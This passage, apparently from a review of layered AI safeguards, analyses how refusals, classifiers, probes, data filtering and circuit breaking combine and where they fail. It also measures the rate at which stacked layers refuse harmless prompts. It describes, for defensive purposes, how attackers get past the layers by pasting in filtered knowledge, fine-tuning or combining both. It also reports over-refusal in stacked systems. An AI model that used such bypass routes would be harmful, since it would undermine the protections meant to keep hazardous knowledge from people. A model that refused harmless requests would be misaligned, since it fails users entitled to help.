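The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did not include knowledge removal, and no other experiment described here measured how failures of knowledge removal correlate with those of refusals or classifiers. The main reason to expect a low correlation is that a well-disguised request can get past both refusals and a classifier, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

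If that is right, the gain could be large. Suppose refusals and a classifier fail together on 5.5% of requests, as in the earlier example, and the model can still answer 10% of the hazardous questions. If these failures are independent, an attack gets a useful answer 0.55% of the time. A third layer would help much less if its failures were as closely correlated with those of the first two layers as theirs are with each other.

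The failures of the filter and the classifier are still likely to be somewhat correlated, because the two may share a definition of hazardous content, and both would miss a topic that the definition leaves out. The correlation would also be low only for attackers who stick to prompts and don't supply the text that the filter removed.

### Combinations that researchers have tested

Data filtering with circuit breaking is the best-tested combination that includes knowledge removal. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking helped against attacks that supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, which defeat filtering, and filtering helped against fine-tuning, which defeats circuit breaking.

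A correlation averaged over attacks would make this pair look better than it is. Suppose half of all attackers only paste in text, which always defeats one safeguard but never the other, and the rest only fine-tune, which does the reverse. Each safeguard then fails half the time, but never when the other does, so ρ is −1 and the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. An attacker who uses both methods still succeeds every time, which is the weakness O'Brien and colleagues found.

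Rathi and Radford tested filtering combined with refusal training. A model that has never seen a subject might not learn to recognise it and refuse, and earlier work on toxic text had found a similar problem. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common medical questions while answering general instructions normally. They repeated the training three times for each model, then tested it on new questions of both kinds.

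The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. A model that saw the medical tokens but received no training signal from them refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly, because the resulting model hadn't learned which requests to refuse and refused general instructions almost as often as medical questions.

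Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training is easy for a token-filtered model because the model only has to separate words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way, because insults are often made of words that also appear in harmless text. The same explanation may apply to the poor result with document filtering, which leaves stray medical sentences in the training data and so makes the two groups of words harder to separate, though the experiment didn't test this.

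Doubling the correct refusals is a gain, but it adds less security than it appears to. The test questions were plain, so the result shows that refusals generalize to new questions, not that they survive a jailbreak. A model that knows almost no medicine also has little to reveal when its refusals fail. The extra refusals would matter most when an attacker supplies the missing text, which Rathi and Radford didn't test. The refusals do help honest users. Without refusal training, one of the filtered models answered a health question by claiming that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, which is worse than refusing.

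Filtering training data might also affect a classifier that reads the model's activations. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to pick out medical tokens and found that they worked almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. But the filtered models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a probe on a model trained without virology might detect that a conversation concerns virology but be poor at distinguishing a vaccine question from a weapons question. A developer that uses both filtering and a probe would need to test them together.

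Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe paired with a separate classifier did better than two separate classifiers. The probe was trained on data from the same distribution as the classifiers, so the advantage probably comes from what the probe takes as input. This fits Yang's results, in which adding a different kind of check helped more than adding another model that read the same text.

### The cost in false refusals

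When any layer can block a request, false refusals add up across layers. If two layers wrongly refuse harmless requests with probabilities f₁ and f₂, a harmless request fails with probability

f₁ + f₂ − P(both refuse)

Two layers that each refuse 1% of harmless requests together refuse 1.99% if they are independent and about 1.5% if ρ is 0.5. Correlation between layers therefore reduces the number of harmless requests refused but increases the number of attacks missed. The layer that adds the most protection, because it catches attacks the others miss, also tends to refuse harmless requests the others would allow.

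Layering safeguards can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna-7B refused 8% of them by itself, 26% with the guard model, and 83% with all seven safeguards. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model reduced attack success only from 0.03 to 0.02, which may be due to chance.

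Testing the layers separately again made the stack look better than it was. In those tests, 60% of the harmless prompts in the first set were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused all of those and 23 more. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or how the model answers it, so the other safeguards had to handle prompts or answers that weren't in their separate tests. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

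Both sets contain prompts that are unusually likely to provoke refusals, so the rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, though it is hard to predict how much lower from a single calibration. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block 1% of general instructions, and at that setting it blocked about a quarter of the harmless counterparts.

Production systems avoid many of these false refusals with cascades like Anthropic's, in which the first stage can't refuse anything by itself. But an attack succeeds if either stage misses it, so a cascade doesn't multiply protection the way layers that can each refuse on their own do. If each stage missed 10% of attacks and ρ were 0.5, the cascade would let through 14.5%, more than either stage alone. The first stage therefore has to flag far more traffic than the whole system refuses, and Anthropic's escalates about 110 times as much.

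Better training can sometimes reduce both missed attacks and false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that adding training examples generated from a written list of harmless topics improved their classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry gives it low scores, so the developer can set a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. In early experiments, they also reduced false refusals by finding harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the list and retraining the classifier.

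The drawback of filtering is that it removes knowledge for every user, including a virologist whom a classifier could have exempted. Few customers would notice the loss of a narrow subject such as specialist virology, but many would notice the loss of chemistry or programming. Filtering doesn't add to the total number of false refusals unless the developer pairs it badly with refusal training, as happened with document filtering.

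Adding another classifier that can refuse a conversation on its own is harder to justify. Suppose a service refuses 0.05% of harmless conversations, or 500 in a million. Adding a second classifier with the same rate would raise that to as many as 1,000. If the two are as closely correlated as Yang's pair of judges, the second would roughly halve the number of attacks that get through. That trade-off may be acceptable for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but not for most other subjects.
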